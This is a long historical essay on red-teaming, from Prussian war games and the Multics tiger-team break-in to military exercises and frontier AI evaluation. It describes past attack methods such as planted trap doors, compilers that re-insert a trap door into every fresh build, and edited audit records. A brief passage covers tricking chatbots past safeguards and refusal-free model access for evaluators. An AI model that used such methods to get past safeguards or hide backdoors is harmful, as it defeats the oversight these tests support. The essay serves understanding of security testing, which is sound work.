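# Red-Teaming and Its Delay Behind the Builders It Checks: A History from Tiger Teams to Frontier AI

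## What a red team is and what it means for one to be late

Red-teaming means appointing people to attack an organisation's own plans or systems, so that the organisation learns its weaknesses before an enemy, a thief or a competitor can use them. The attackers are the red team, and the people who build, own or defend the target are the blue team. Armies and intelligence agencies keep red teams, drug companies hire them before a patent runs out, and other firms hire them to try to break into the firms' own offices and networks. AI developers have taken up the practice more recently, and some of the attackers are now programs. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers "a group of people or automated systems".

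The familiar complaint that red teams always come late is hard to check because it doesn't specify what they are late for. A team can start work after the design is settled, or it can find a flaw that a criminal found a year earlier. A team that gives managers a correct and timely warning is not late, even if they don't act on it.

The "red" in "red team" comes from Prussian war games. In 1812 George Leopold von Reisswitz presented a tabletop battle game to the Prussian king, and in 1824 the army adopted a version by his son, with small blocks standing for troops on an accurate map. Blue blocks were Prussian and red blocks were the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US government, ran simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The phrase "red team" dates from those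 years. At the Council on Foreign Relations' launch of his book *Red Team*, Micah Zenko said that the earliest public use he had found was in a 1963 column. It described a Pentagon game about buying a bomber, in which a red team reasoned backwards from the end result to how it had come about. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, called the players his devil's advocates.

### Three types of red team

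The official US definition is narrow. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *red team* as a group authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an enterprise's security, to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), written by a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, is much broader. It counts as a red team any group that an enterprise sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes or assumptions. An academic who, uninvited, finds a flaw that a red team would have found may help the enterprise just as much, but is not its red team.

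The Board sorted red teams into three types:

- **Surrogate adversaries** play the enemy. The opposing force at the US Army's National Training Center fights visiting units with an enemy's presumed tactics, and people who attack a computer network at its owner's request belong here too. A surrogate need not copy anyone in particular. Since the early 1970s a US Navy programme has looked for ways to put the Navy's own missile submarines at risk, judging each by physics and operational realities rather than by a known enemy's habits.
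- **Devil's advocates** argue against a plan or an assessment. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld read the same data on foreign ballistic missiles as the intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions about the threat.
- **Sources of independent judgement** are mostly advisory boards, often of people who have held senior posts in industry or government, who act as a sounding board for the official who convened them.

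In *Red Team*, Zenko divides the field into simulations, vulnerability probes and alternative analyses. The Board counts both war games and break-ins as surrogate adversaries, but Zenko puts them in separate classes. His division is more useful for thinking about timing, because a vulnerability probe can't begin until the builders have made a building or network to break into, while an alternative analysis needs only a plan on paper.

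### The parts of the process

The team is only one part of what the Defense Science Board calls the red-teaming process. Someone commissions the work and sets its scope, and someone decides what the team may see and when it starts. The team then reports to one person, and often a different person has to act on the report. Delays can happen at any of these steps.

Zenko puts the boss's backing first. Without it, he told a Council on Foreign Relations audience, a red team gets neither the money nor the access it needs, and nobody uses what it produces. He recommends appointing outsiders because "you can't grade your own homework." The staff who set up a network, he argued, do not think about it as deviously as a street hacker would, however careful they are.

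The organiser decides how much access a red team gets. The Navy's submarine team sees the details of the vessels it studies. The Missile Defense Agency had a red team made up entirely of British citizens, who worked from foreign and unclassified American sources and had no direct contact with the blue team. Both arrangements make sense, since the Navy's team studies what is physically possible and the British team studied what a foreigner could work out.

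Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three grades of access to AI models in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Black-box access lets a tester send the model queries and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the model's internal activations and the ability to train it further. They argue that deeper access lowers the chance that a dangerous ability goes unnoticed. Access also affects how long testing takes, because a tester who cannot look inside has to find by repeated trial what an insider might see directly.

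The Board warned against calling in a red team only after major problems had appeared, but also against using one so early and so heavily that it kills a promising idea.

A red team can report a problem without anyone fixing it. The submarine team answers to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management chain who can order corrections. Many commercial teams don't report to anyone like that. Zenko described testers who break into a company, hand over a list of corrective steps, and watch an executive call the findings troubling and then set them aside for good. He said such testers keep finding the same weak passwords.

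### Penetration tests and capability evaluations

Two other kinds of test are often called red-teaming. One is the penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a defined system and list its flaws, within limits of time, resources and skill. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) describes a standard method in which testers study the system with full knowledge of how it works, identify likely vulnerabilities, and then try to exploit them. All parties agree on the rules beforehand.

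In the same catalogue of controls, a red team exercise targets the organisation rather than a component. The attackers may telephone an employee, send a deceptive email or read a password over someone's shoulder, and the exercise also tests whether the defenders can respond. NIST describes penetration testing as mainly laboratory work and red team exercises as closer to real-world conditions. A company can therefore pass a penetration test of its payroll server but fail a red team exercise because a clerk gives an attacker the login.

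A capability evaluation measures whether an AI model has dangerous knowledge or skills, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. It usually uses a standard set of tasks so that testers can compare models. A red team adapts its attack to a particular system and often targets its safeguards. If a tester tricks a chatbot into giving instructions for making a poison, the red team has shown that a safeguard failed, but not whether the instructions would help someone more than a web search would. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes current practice for stopping once harmful text appears and rarely checking what a motivated person could have done with ordinary tools.

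An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may ask the developer for a version without refusals, as Charnock and colleagues note. That version has few safeguards left to attack, so a developer could run excellent capability evaluations for months without any adversarial test of its safeguards. People in AI disagree about what counts as "red-teaming," so a date on which "red-teaming began" means little unless we know what the testers were doing.

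### Three delays and an example

Lateness has at least three parts. The **start delay** is the time from when a design is settled to when it first undergoes adversarial testing. The **discovery delay** is the time from when a flaw is introduced to when the red team finds it. The **repair delay** is the time from that discovery to when a fix is in actual use, not just in a test version or a memo.

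Take an invented product with one flaw:

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The builders fix the design, with the flaw in it |
| 15 | The red team starts its first test |
| 17 | The red team finds the flaw |
| 18 | The company releases the product |
| 20 | The fix reaches users |

The start delay is 15 months, the discovery delay 17 and the repair delay 3. Users are exposed to the flaw for 2 months, from release to fix. The exposure is the month in which the flaw entered, plus the discovery and repair delays, minus the month of release, which here gives 0 + 17 + 3 − 18 = 2. If the result is negative, the flaw was fixed before release and the exposure is zero.

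The start delay is not part of that sum, but for any flaw present from the beginning, the discovery delay is at least as long as the start delay. If the same team had started in month 6 and again taken two months to find the flaw, and the builders had again taken three to fix it, the fix would have been ready in month 11, seven months before the release. The company knew about the flaw when it shipped, and it would also have brought the exposure to zero by repairing the flaw in one month instead of three or by holding the release until month 20.

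Suppose instead that the red team finds the flaw in month 8, but management ignores the report until month 17 and then spends three months on the repair. The fix still arrives in month 20, and users are still exposed for two months. From outside, this history looks the same as the one in the table, but the discovery delay is 8 months instead of 17, and the repair delay is 12 months instead of 3. Anyone who blamed the red team and paid for earlier testing would be spending money on the wrong part of the process.

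The start delay and the discovery delay can also differ because of when the flaw is introduced. If a programmer introduces it in month 14, the start delay is still 15 months but the discovery delay is only 3. A long start delay is a problem mainly for mistakes in the original design, which also have the most later work built on them.

### Behind the builders, or behind the attackers

"Red teams always trail" can mean two things, and people confuse them. The first is that red teams trail the builders. This is partly true by definition, because nobody can find a coding error before the code is written, so the delay in finding it can't be less than zero. It is a weak criticism because it applies equally to proofreaders.

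A red team can attack a design while it is still an idea. *Red Teaming* (Sandoz, 2001) describes a US military experiment of 1999 and 2000 on finding and destroying mobile missile launchers with sensors that did not yet exist but were projected for about 2015. Sandoz led the red team, which invented the missile force and countermeasures that an adaptive enemy might have by then. If a team attacks a draft before anyone has fixed the design, the start delay is negative.

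Majumdar and colleagues want the same from AI developers. They complain that many AI companies test only what they have already built. They want red teams to work from the start of a project, asking whether the problem needs AI at all and how an adversary might exploit the result, and again at the design stage, looking for weak points in the architecture. This early work may only go so far, because a paper exercise can expose a bad assumption but cannot show how a trained model will respond to a particular hostile input. The team can't find flaws of that kind until a model exists, so the delay worth arguing about is the time from then until the first serious attack on it.

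The other meaning of "late" is that a red team trails something more important than the builders, either the attackers or the point after which a decision is too hard to reverse. Neither is true by definition, so each has to be checked case by case against dates.

Suppose a criminal in this example discovers the flaw in month 19, two months after the red team. The fix doesn't arrive until month 20, so the criminal has a month to use the flaw. The organisation was too slow to fix it even though the red team found it first. A record that gives only the date of the break-in doesn't show whether the flaw was found too late or fixed too late.

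A red team can be too late even before an attacker appears or anything is built, because the decision it would test has already been made. Zenko's example was the US campaign against Islamic State. He said very few people had access to President Obama's speech of 10 September 2014 before he gave it. Officials in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies who thought its aim was unreachable first saw the strategy when they already had to carry it out. They might have been able to challenge it if someone had brought them in earlier. A red team is late in this sense when its findings can no longer change anything. According to the Defense Science Board, the Air Force's red team counted it a success when its data changed a development plan or a purchase.

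### What would count against "always"

A single good counterexample would disprove the literal claim that red teams are "always" late. The red team would have to have found a serious flaw before any known attacker did, and early enough for the builders to change course, and the fix would have to have been in use before anyone was harmed. Showing this requires dates for each step. An organisation's statement that it tested "before release" is not enough, because testing in month 17 is also before release.

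When a red team finds problems early and nobody acts on them, the case counts against part of the claim that red teams lag behind builders. The US Federal Aviation Administration formed a red team in 1995 that repeatedly smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners. The team reported the weaknesses years before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and by Zenko's account the agency did little with the reports. This is evidence that the red team was on time and that the long delay was in making repairs.

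A test that finds no failures does not show that the red team was early. The team may have missed failures because it had too little access or too few people, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low.

The weaker claim, that red teams are usually late, is more plausible but harder to test, because published cases are not a representative sample. When a red team catches a flaw and the builders fix it before a breach, there is no inquiry and the company has little reason to tell anyone. Failures, by contrast, lead to commissions and books. Flaws that neither side has found are not recorded at all. A fair estimate would need a list of flaws chosen without regard to outcome, with the dates each was introduced, found and fixed.

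## Tiger teams and the failure of penetrate and patch, 1967 to 1985

Early computers ran one job at a time. People handed in punched cards and came back hours later for the printout, and anyone who wanted to protect a secret calculation could lock the computer room. Time-sharing removed that protection. By 1963 a machine at MIT could serve 24 people at once over the university's telephone lines, with their programs and data in the same memory.

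MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, date the first authoritative statement of the danger to a computer conference in the spring of 1967. Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) said there that a secure system must treat every user's program as hostile. He said some products on the market stopped one program from overwriting another's memory but not from reading it. By then, RAND had already tried to break into a few early time-sharing systems for the government.

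### Two panels ask for security in the design

The Defense Department soon had to decide whether a large contractor could sell commercial customers time on an IBM mainframe that it used for a classified aircraft project. The department found that it had no policy on the matter. In October 1967 it set up a task force under Willis Ware of RAND, whose report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), took more than two years.

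Ware's group distinguished between closed and open environments. In a closed environment, every user had a security clearance, and guards and protected lines kept everyone else away from the terminals. The group thought the technology of 1970 could make a system acceptably safe there, but not in an open environment, where people without clearances used unguarded terminals. It also asked for an official body to certify systems, and wanted designers to build in security controls "before the fact".

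Few designers outside the defence industry could read this advice. Officials had classified the Defense Science Board report Confidential, partly because readers might take it for official policy. The Pentagon's research agency declassified it in October 1975. When RAND reissued the report in 1979, Ware wrote in a new foreword that civilian agencies and industry at large had generally not had access to it.

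Major Roger Schell of the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division thought that Ware's group had described the problem but offered almost no solutions. In February 1972 he commissioned another study from a panel led by a consultant, James Anderson. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) followed that October. As MacKenzie and Pottinger summarise it, the panel held that no existing computer could safely store information that some of its users had no clearance to see. The Air Force had to keep separate machines for separate levels of secrecy or clear everybody to the highest level, and the panel estimated that this wasted $100 million a year.

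The panel also reported that tiger teams, the groups that the military authorised to break into its own computers, had succeeded whenever they tried to get around a system's controls. The panel thought that continuing to patch the holes would be expensive and probably futile, and it proposed an $8 million research programme instead.

### The attack on Multics

The best-documented of these break-ins was against Multics, a time-sharing operating system that should have been the hardest to enter. MIT and its partners began designing it in 1965, and Honeywell later sold it. Van Vleck, in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, recalls that on every other computer of the mid-1960s, a user who could run a program could take over the machine. He and the other designers of Multics wanted access controls that nobody could bypass. The Air Force wanted a single computer in the Pentagon for both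 Secret and Top Secret work, and in February 1972 a study identified Multics as a candidate.

The Air Force proposed a research project to Honeywell to make Multics more secure, but Honeywell declined, saying Multics was already secure enough. According to Karger and Schell's 2002 retrospective, *Thirty Years Later*, the Air Force then had Multics attacked to get evidence that it needed improving. The testers therefore wanted to find flaws, but this matters less than it would in an opinion survey because a break-in either works or it doesn't.

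Paul Karger, a second lieutenant, and Schell did the work part-time with help from MITRE, a non-profit research company. Both had worked on Multics at MIT, Karger as an undergraduate and Schell as a doctoral student, and a rumor spread that they had broken in using special privileges, which they deny. They had left the Multics team months before anyone thought of the analysis, and they used no privileged accounts on the machines they attacked. The Air Force bought computer time at MIT and at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix, as any customer could, under contracts that named security testing as the purpose. They had the source code, as did every user at MIT.

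They first postulated a weakness and confirmed that it existed. They then rehearsed the attack on a second Multics machine, which belonged to the Air Force, so that MIT's operators would not see their mistakes. After that, they used the attack on the target at MIT.

One of the flaws came from a shortcut the programmers had taken for speed. When a user asked for a file, Multics checked whether the user was entitled to it and then carried out the request. The user could change the request between these two steps, so Multics would carry out a request it had not checked.

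Van Vleck describes a different hole, in a part of the system that had been used for a student's thesis and no longer did anything useful. It handled its inputs incorrectly, and the team used this flaw to make the core of Multics alter itself. They then installed a tool that could read any file and copied MIT's password list. Van Vleck had written the code that scrambled those passwords, and at a meeting in a Honeywell conference room the team handed him his own password on a slip of paper.

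Multics also kept a record of when each file had last changed, which should have given the intruders away. The team edited the record.

Karger and Schell reported in June 1974 that their attack had taken 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. The hours amount to less than seven weeks for one person, while the system's designers had made security a main goal for most of a decade.

The team also tested whether an enemy could plant a new flaw. A trap door is a small set of hidden instructions that lets whoever knows about it past the normal checks. The team put one into the software for the older Multics machine, the 645. It responded only to a password, so that nobody would trigger it by accident or in quality testing. Honeywell was phasing out the 645 and never distributed that version. The team put another into the software for the new model, the 6180, on the development machine at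 MIT. Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Air Force's computer in the Pentagon basement, where the team checked that it had arrived.

This trap door was harmless unless one instruction was changed. Karger and Schell hinted at it in their published report, but nobody found it for about another year. It was found during an intensive security audit at General Motors, another Multics customer, because it returned an odd error. Van Vleck seems to be mistaken in recalling that nobody ever discovered a back door in a 6180. For several years afterwards, when MIT's system crashed for no clear reason, people called Karger and Schell to ask whether a forgotten trap door was the cause.

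The start delay was about seven years, counting from the published design of 1965, and MIT's users worked on a flawed system for part of that time. The test came early enough to be useful to the Pentagon, because the Air Force was still deciding how far to trust Multics. Karger and Schell concluded that Multics could be used by a group who all had at least a Secret clearance, but not as an open system. The repair delay for the holes was short because the Air Force held back the report until the builders had closed all of them. There is no sign that a hostile user had found the holes first, though a competent spy would have edited the record as the team did.

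### Schell's argument against penetrate and patch

Many managers concluded from break-ins like this one that they should hire a tiger team, fix what it found, and repeat until it found nothing, an approach known as penetrate and patch. Schell, by then a lieutenant colonel, argued in Air University Review (1979) that it could not work.

He used only cases he had taken part in. On an IBM computer that held confidential bids for Air Force contracts, the team asked for the password file by name and the machine printed it. GCOS, a General Electric system in the Pentagon, copied part of its password list into memory to check each login and left the copy where a user could print it. An intelligence organisation spent heavily on fixing GCOS, but the team got around the fixes and could then reach classified information in other computers on the network. A version of GCOS for a major command system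 was required by contract to be secure, but its flaws were so deep that evaluators gave up on repairing it. In every case the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days.

Schell argued from these cases that new testers tend to find new holes, even after an earlier team has found all it can, and that a real attacker is likely to bring in new people. He attributed the holes to oversights in a hard design problem, not to stupidity, and noted that whoever writes the fix faces the same problem and can make the same sort of mistake. His example was Multics. Honeywell's new machine corrected every implementation flaw the team had reported, so the team attacked the new machine at the Phoenix plant and got in again, through a flaw that the corrections had introduced.

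The attacker's job was not difficult either. Junior programmers with no special training had succeeded whenever someone gave them the assignment. Telephone lines and links to other computers exposed a system to far more people than its list of users showed. An attacker could perfect a method on a similar machine elsewhere, as Karger and Schell had done, with little risk of discovery. Most tiger teams looked for accidental flaws, but a serious enemy would prefer to plant a trap door, which stays dormant until someone activates it. The one in Multics took up fewer than 10 instructions out of 100,000, and Schell wrote that Honeywell could not find it even after the team had told the company that it existed and how it worked.

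The designer has to find and patch every hole, while the enemy needs only one that the designer missed.

Karger and Schell had already made a logical argument in their 1974 report: a tiger team can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that none do. One successful break-in proves that a system has a flaw, but proving that it has none would mean accounting for every program that anyone could ever run on it, and a team that fails to break in has tried only a few of them. In *Security* (2000), Irvine calculates how long it would take to rule out by trial a trap door that opens when a user types a particular eight-character name and a particular eight-character password. There are about 10<sup>19</sup> possible names and as many passwords, so a tester would have to try 10<sup>38</sup> pairs. At ten million trials a second, one machine would get through somewhat under 10<sup>15</sup>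 a year. A billion such machines would need about 10<sup>14</sup> years, some 10,000 times the age of the universe.

Schell therefore thought the Air Force was lucky that its computers were so easy to break into, because nobody could believe they were safe. He expected more danger once tiger teams could no longer break in and managers took this as proof of security.

His evidence is limited to one officer's list of cases, all involving systems that somebody had proposed to trust with secrets, and he was promoting a rival method that he had helped to invent. The cases show that patching failed on the operating systems of the 1970s, but not how many holes remained after each round or whether the next hole took longer to find. Researchers only built quantitative models of that later. A break-in could also lead to a defence against a whole class of errors, rather than a patch for one hole. Van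 Vleck writes that the hole in the leftover thesis code prompted two of his colleagues to propose a change to the hardware. Honeywell built it into the 6180, which from then on checked such inputs automatically.

### The reference monitor and the security kernel

If attacks cannot establish that a system is safe, its builders need some other way to convince people. The Anderson panel's answer, which Schell had formulated, was to concentrate everything that security depends on in one small part of the system and then to verify that part by analysis. They called the idea a reference monitor. It is the combination of hardware and software that checks every attempt by any program to reach any data, and it has to meet three conditions:

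1. Every access goes through it. If a program can reach a file by another route, the check is useless.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small and simple enough for people to examine completely. Otherwise nobody can know whether the other two conditions hold.

A security kernel puts this idea into practice as a kind of miniature operating system underneath the ordinary one. The ordinary system might contain hundreds of thousands of instructions, including programmers' mistakes or trap doors planted by an enemy, but these would not expose any secrets as long as the kernel was correct. The defender now had to get one small part of the system right instead of finding every hole in it.

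Getting the kernel right required an exact statement of what it should enforce. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE supplied the best-known one between 1972 and 1976. One of its rules, familiar from paper documents, is that a person with a Secret clearance may not read a Top Secret file. The other, "no write down", forbids a program that is reading a Top Secret file from writing to a file with a lower classification. People who handle paper don't need this rule, because their employers trust them not to copy secrets into the wrong folder. A computer needs it because of the Trojan horse, a useful program that secretly does something harmful. Suppose an analyst with a Top Secret clearance runs a sorting program that also tries to copy her files to an unclassified one. The kernel refuses the copy even if no tester has ever suspected the program.

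Bell and LaPadula also proved that a system starting in a secure state stays secure if every change obeys the rules. An evaluator can therefore check each kind of change once instead of trying endless sequences of changes.

MITRE built a trial kernel for a small commercial computer, the PDP-11/45. It was running in 1974 and had only about 1,000 instructions. A tiger team tried to break in and failed. Schell rightly mentioned this only in passing, since he himself argued that a failed attack proves little. He relied instead on the mathematical check of the design. For the program itself, though, the builders had depended more on careful engineering and testing than on proof.

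Schell's description of the kernel design as "penetration-proof" was too strong, because the proofs covered only the routes that the mathematical model described. A program that sent documents to printers, for example, had to read Top Secret files and also write to the queue for unclassified printing, so designers had to exempt it from the no-write-down rule and trust it not to leak secrets. Programs could also pass information through covert channels, which the rules did not cover. A Top Secret program could open and close a shared file in a pattern, and an unclassified program could detect when the file was busy and read the pattern as a code, one bit at a time. Engineers could slow these channels but not remove them all.

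### The work stops, and the Orange Book follows

In August 1976 the Air Force ordered an end to its computer security programme, including a joint project with Honeywell, MIT and MITRE to rebuild Multics around a kernel. According to Schell, the Air Force had completed $8 million of work, and a full prototype would have cost another $10 million or so over four years. If the Anderson panel's estimate was right, the Air Force was losing $10 million about every five weeks.

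Schell gave several reasons for the decision. Officials expected industry to solve the problem unprompted. They also asked for examples of enemy agents caught in the act, which were practically impossible to get, and no office was clearly responsible if a computer's controls failed. Schell was not a neutral witness, since the programme was his own. MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest that his superiors may also have doubted whether the Air Force alone should pay to solve a problem of the whole Defense Department. On either account, the delay came after the tiger team had done its job. The builders had closed the individual holes by 1974, but nobody rebuilt Multics around a kernel, a step Karger and Schell had called essential for open use.

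The kernel idea survived as a standard. In 1982 the Defense Department formally established a computer security centre inside the NSA to evaluate commercial products. Its criteria, which everyone called the Orange Book, reached a final draft in 1983 and appeared in definitive form in 1985. They sorted systems into classes by how much reason there was to trust them:

| Class | What a system needed |
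|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection or none |
| C | Audit records, and controls that let users decide who may see their files |
| B | Security labels on data, and access rules that users cannot override |
| B2 | In addition, a clearly defined formal model of the security policy |
| B3 | In addition, a convincing argument that the specification of the security-critical part agrees with the model |
| A1 | In addition, a demonstration of that agreement with an approved automated verification tool |

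The Defense Department wanted class B or above for systems containing information that some of their users were not allowed to see. In the higher classes, an evaluator could compare a specification with a model before anyone wrote the program. This in principle removed the start delay.

Even A1 did not require proof that the program matched its specification, because such proofs took too long. One of the few projects to complete one, for a program of more than 4,000 lines, suggested that a highly trained specialist could verify two to six lines a day. At that rate, 4,000 lines would take one specialist about 670 to 2,000 working days. There were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had written a leading theorem-proving program, called it nonsense to certify a design and leave the running program unproved. Peter Neumann of the research institute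 SRI defended the practice, arguing that a proof about the program is worthless if the specification is wrong.

Neumann also told MacKenzie and Pottinger that by the time a system had passed evaluation, the vendor had "moved on to three or four versions later". A customer who insisted on an evaluated product would therefore have been buying an old one. This is one well-placed expert's recollection, and he named no product and gave no number of months, so it can't establish how long evaluations usually took.

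Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor, the first system to reach A1, took a great deal of effort because the verification tools were slow and left people to do much of the analysis by hand. Autodin II, a military network that the Defense Department ordered in 1976 with a kernel and formal verification, ran two and a half years late, partly because of a court fight over what "formal specification" meant. The department cancelled it in 1982. Stephen Walker, the Pentagon official who had campaigned for the evaluation centre, complained that the centre made developers move their verification tools to Multics just as everyone else was moving to stand-alone machines.

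Multics received its B2 rating in September 1985, more than eleven years after the report on its flaws. Evaluation took up less than half of that time, since the centre did not formally exist for the first eight years. The rating covered the improvements that Honeywell had at first declined to make. Honeywell shipped them to every customer as part of the standard product, and Karger and Schell say this is why ordinary applications worked with them. On other systems, the security features were optional extras that many programmers didn't know existed.

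### The compiler trap door

The Multics team was years ahead on one kind of attack. Karger and Schell planted trap doors by changing the machine code, the form a computer runs, so the changes did not appear in the source code that programmers read. A careful customer could remove the trap doors by translating the source code into machine code again, and the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source code for this purpose.

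In their 1974 report, Karger and Schell explained why a fresh translation of the operating system might not remove a trap door. Another program, the compiler, does the translation. If an enemy tampered with it, the compiler could insert a trap door every time it translated the operating system. It could also detect when it was translating a new copy of itself and insert the tampering there too, so the trap door would survive every fresh translation.

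Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, later built such a compiler and used it on an early version of Unix. He described it in 1984 in his lecture for the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and the idea became one of the best known in computer security. Thompson credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" and asked for a better reference. Karger and Schell sent him a new copy of their report, and he corrected the citation when the lecture was reprinted.

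This was a red team's published warning about an attack that no known enemy had yet used. It also affected the rules. The Orange Book required developers of A1 systems to produce new versions from source code with a strictly controlled compiler, but developers who did not seek an A1 rating had no such obligation.

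## Military red teams: early warnings, late hearings

The Air Force's tiger team reported on Multics in 1974, and two years later the Air Force cancelled the work that would have addressed the team's warning. Red teams elsewhere in the American military have had similar experiences. When the Defense Science Board reviewed them in 2003, its chairman called the Pentagon's record of using them mixed at best. Most of the reasons the Board gave have little to do with how well the teams attack.

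### Why red teams fail

A red team may fail because nobody has given it a clear job. Members of the Board's task force said they had rarely received a clear objective when they served on red teams themselves. A team can also lose its independence, either because the bureaucracy absorbs it or because its members start guessing what their sponsor wants to hear. If it works too far from the people who make decisions, they ignore it. If it rarely talks to the blue team, it becomes one more critic on the sidelines, and the Pentagon already has many. A team that leaks its findings loses the trust of the officials who might have acted on them. Teams that play the enemy may also assume the enemy thinks like Americans, or have too little money and talent to challenge the blue team.

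The complaint about timing came from Joint Forces Command, which was then working out how the separate services should fight together. Its representatives told the Board that they needed red teams earlier, before the command had committed large sums "and therefore egos / careers" to an idea. After that point, a finding that the idea doesn't work also reflects on the officers who backed it.

Sandoz's experiment with mobile missile launchers suggests a way to address the Board's opposite worry, that early criticism can kill a good idea. The organisers barred his red team from launching from towns or forests and required it to keep up a certain rate of fire. They also barred it from using its air defences aggressively, because that would have stopped Blue from learning how to manage its sensors and pick targets. Sandoz published the main restrictions and listed countermeasures that the team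 had devised but not used, such as electronic decoys and disposable launchers, for later experiments. A half-formed idea can reasonably face a weakened opponent at first, as long as everyone knows what the organisers held back and a stronger opponent comes later.

Early challenges have sometimes worked. Between 1923 and 1935, the US Naval War College ran war games suggesting that aircraft carriers could fight independently of battleships, and the results influenced which ships the Navy bought. After Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, the country had carriers to fight with. The Board chose this example knowing how the war had gone, so it doesn't show how often such games mislead.

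### Missile submarines and missile defence

The Navy's programme for protecting its missile submarines had survived for about three decades by the time the Board described it. Besides the programme's access to the vessels and its senior customer, the Board credited steady funding, very able people and a widely accepted purpose. The programme also worked closely with the intelligence agencies without being subordinate to them. The Navy's own submarine hunters were an unofficial second customer, because a method that could find an American submarine might also find a Soviet one.

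Because the team reasoned from physics, it could look for weaknesses before the enemy did. If a submarine leaves a trace that some sensor could detect, the weakness exists whether or not anyone has built the sensor. From the mid-1980s the programme turned to assessing what the intelligence agencies had found, and more recently it has studied terrorism and security in port. The Board called the programme a success, but its account includes no specific weaknesses or repair dates, so the length of any delays remains unknown.

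The Missile Defense Agency and its predecessors had also used red teams for almost two decades, with less effect. Some worked out what an enemy might add to its missiles, such as decoys, to get past American defences. Their work generally went into "evaluate-to" threats, which officials use to assess a system. The engineers worked mainly from "design-to" threats, which came from intelligence. The Board found that the evaluate-to threats tended to have little influence on the programme.

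Sandoz had described the rule behind this two years earlier. Most weapons purchases are driven by an officially validated threat, usually one for which intelligence agencies already have evidence. A red team may describe a decoy that any competent enemy could build, but under this rule the warning counts for little until somebody sees an enemy building one. The design will therefore change late, even if the team gave its warning years early. Schell had met the same demand for evidence in the 1970s.

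One missile-defence team tried to get around the problem by building the hardware. In 1992 an earlier panel of the Defense Science Board worried that the programme was neglecting simple countermeasures. The agency's predecessor then set up a workshop at an air base in New Mexico, where groups of about six young officers and civil servants with recent engineering degrees tried to defeat the defence. They had no classified information about it and built their devices with commercial electronics and ordinary machine tools. Several of the devices worked in flight tests, but the Board still could not tell whether the workshop had much effect on the programme.

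The 1998 Rumsfeld commission on foreign missiles affected the programme's managers more than any other outside challenge. According to the Board, it also made the organisation readier to accept later red-team work that went beyond standard intelligence estimates. The young engineers had flight tests to support their case, but the commission, created by Congress and led by a former Secretary of Defense, had much more authority.

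### Millennium Challenge 2002

Joint Forces Command had recently called in a red team after the money was committed. In the summer of 2002 it ran Millennium Challenge, the largest American military experiment up to then. Congress had ordered the experiment, which took two years and $250 million to prepare. It combined computer simulation with live manoeuvres and involved 13,500 personnel. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a way of winning quickly by knowing far more than the enemy. The scenario, set in 2007, put an American force against a rogue general on the Persian Gulf.

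General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, picked retired Marine lieutenant general Paul Van Riper to play the enemy. Kernan told reporters beforehand that the opposing force could win.

Blue issued an ultimatum and moved its fleet into the Gulf. Van Riper expected an attack and struck first. He had sent sensitive orders by courier and used lights to signal aircraft from control towers, which left Blue little to intercept. His forces fired missiles from the shore, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reports that they sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes. Just Security puts the number at 16. Real paratroopers and marines were waiting to carry out a landing, so Kernan had the simulated fleet refloated.

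Van Riper set out his objections in a secret report dated three days before the experiment ended, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The control group, which umpired the game, had counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship. He wrote that it had worked backwards from the smallest fleet Blue could continue with. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed him and sent orders straight to his chief of staff. Red had to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could strike them. One set of night rules allowed only Blue to start a land battle. Blue lacked the strength to take four disputed islands, so the control group had Red's troops surrender on two of them. It also refused to let Red use chemical weapons. When Blue's sensors could not find the Red general, the group scripted his location for the final raid.

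Van Riper concluded that anyone assessing the concept should remember that after 29 July Blue no longer faced a thinking enemy who could win.

Kernan replied at a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. Troops in an exercise practise established methods while their commanders see how well they do, but the organisers of an experiment need certain events to happen so that they can study them. The command had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing zone with chemicals, a real commander would have waited or landed elsewhere, but Kernan had neither the time nor another training ground.

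He also had an explanation for the sunken fleet. The live ships had to stay in fixed training lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved their computer counterparts to the same positions. The Navy would normally have stayed beyond the horizon, where it could use its defences. The organisers had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems because they had started shooting at civilian traffic.

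This is a good reason not to treat the ten-minute battle as a forecast, and Van Riper answered only part of it in his report. A retired naval officer, who had assessed the damage independently of the control group, learned that the simulation had prevented Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles. He removed every hit by those missiles and found that only one more ship, a cruiser, would have survived. He did not also correct the fleet's position by moving it back over the horizon. Blue had some advantages too. It fired dozens more missile interceptors than it could have owned in 2007, and Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusion from their success.

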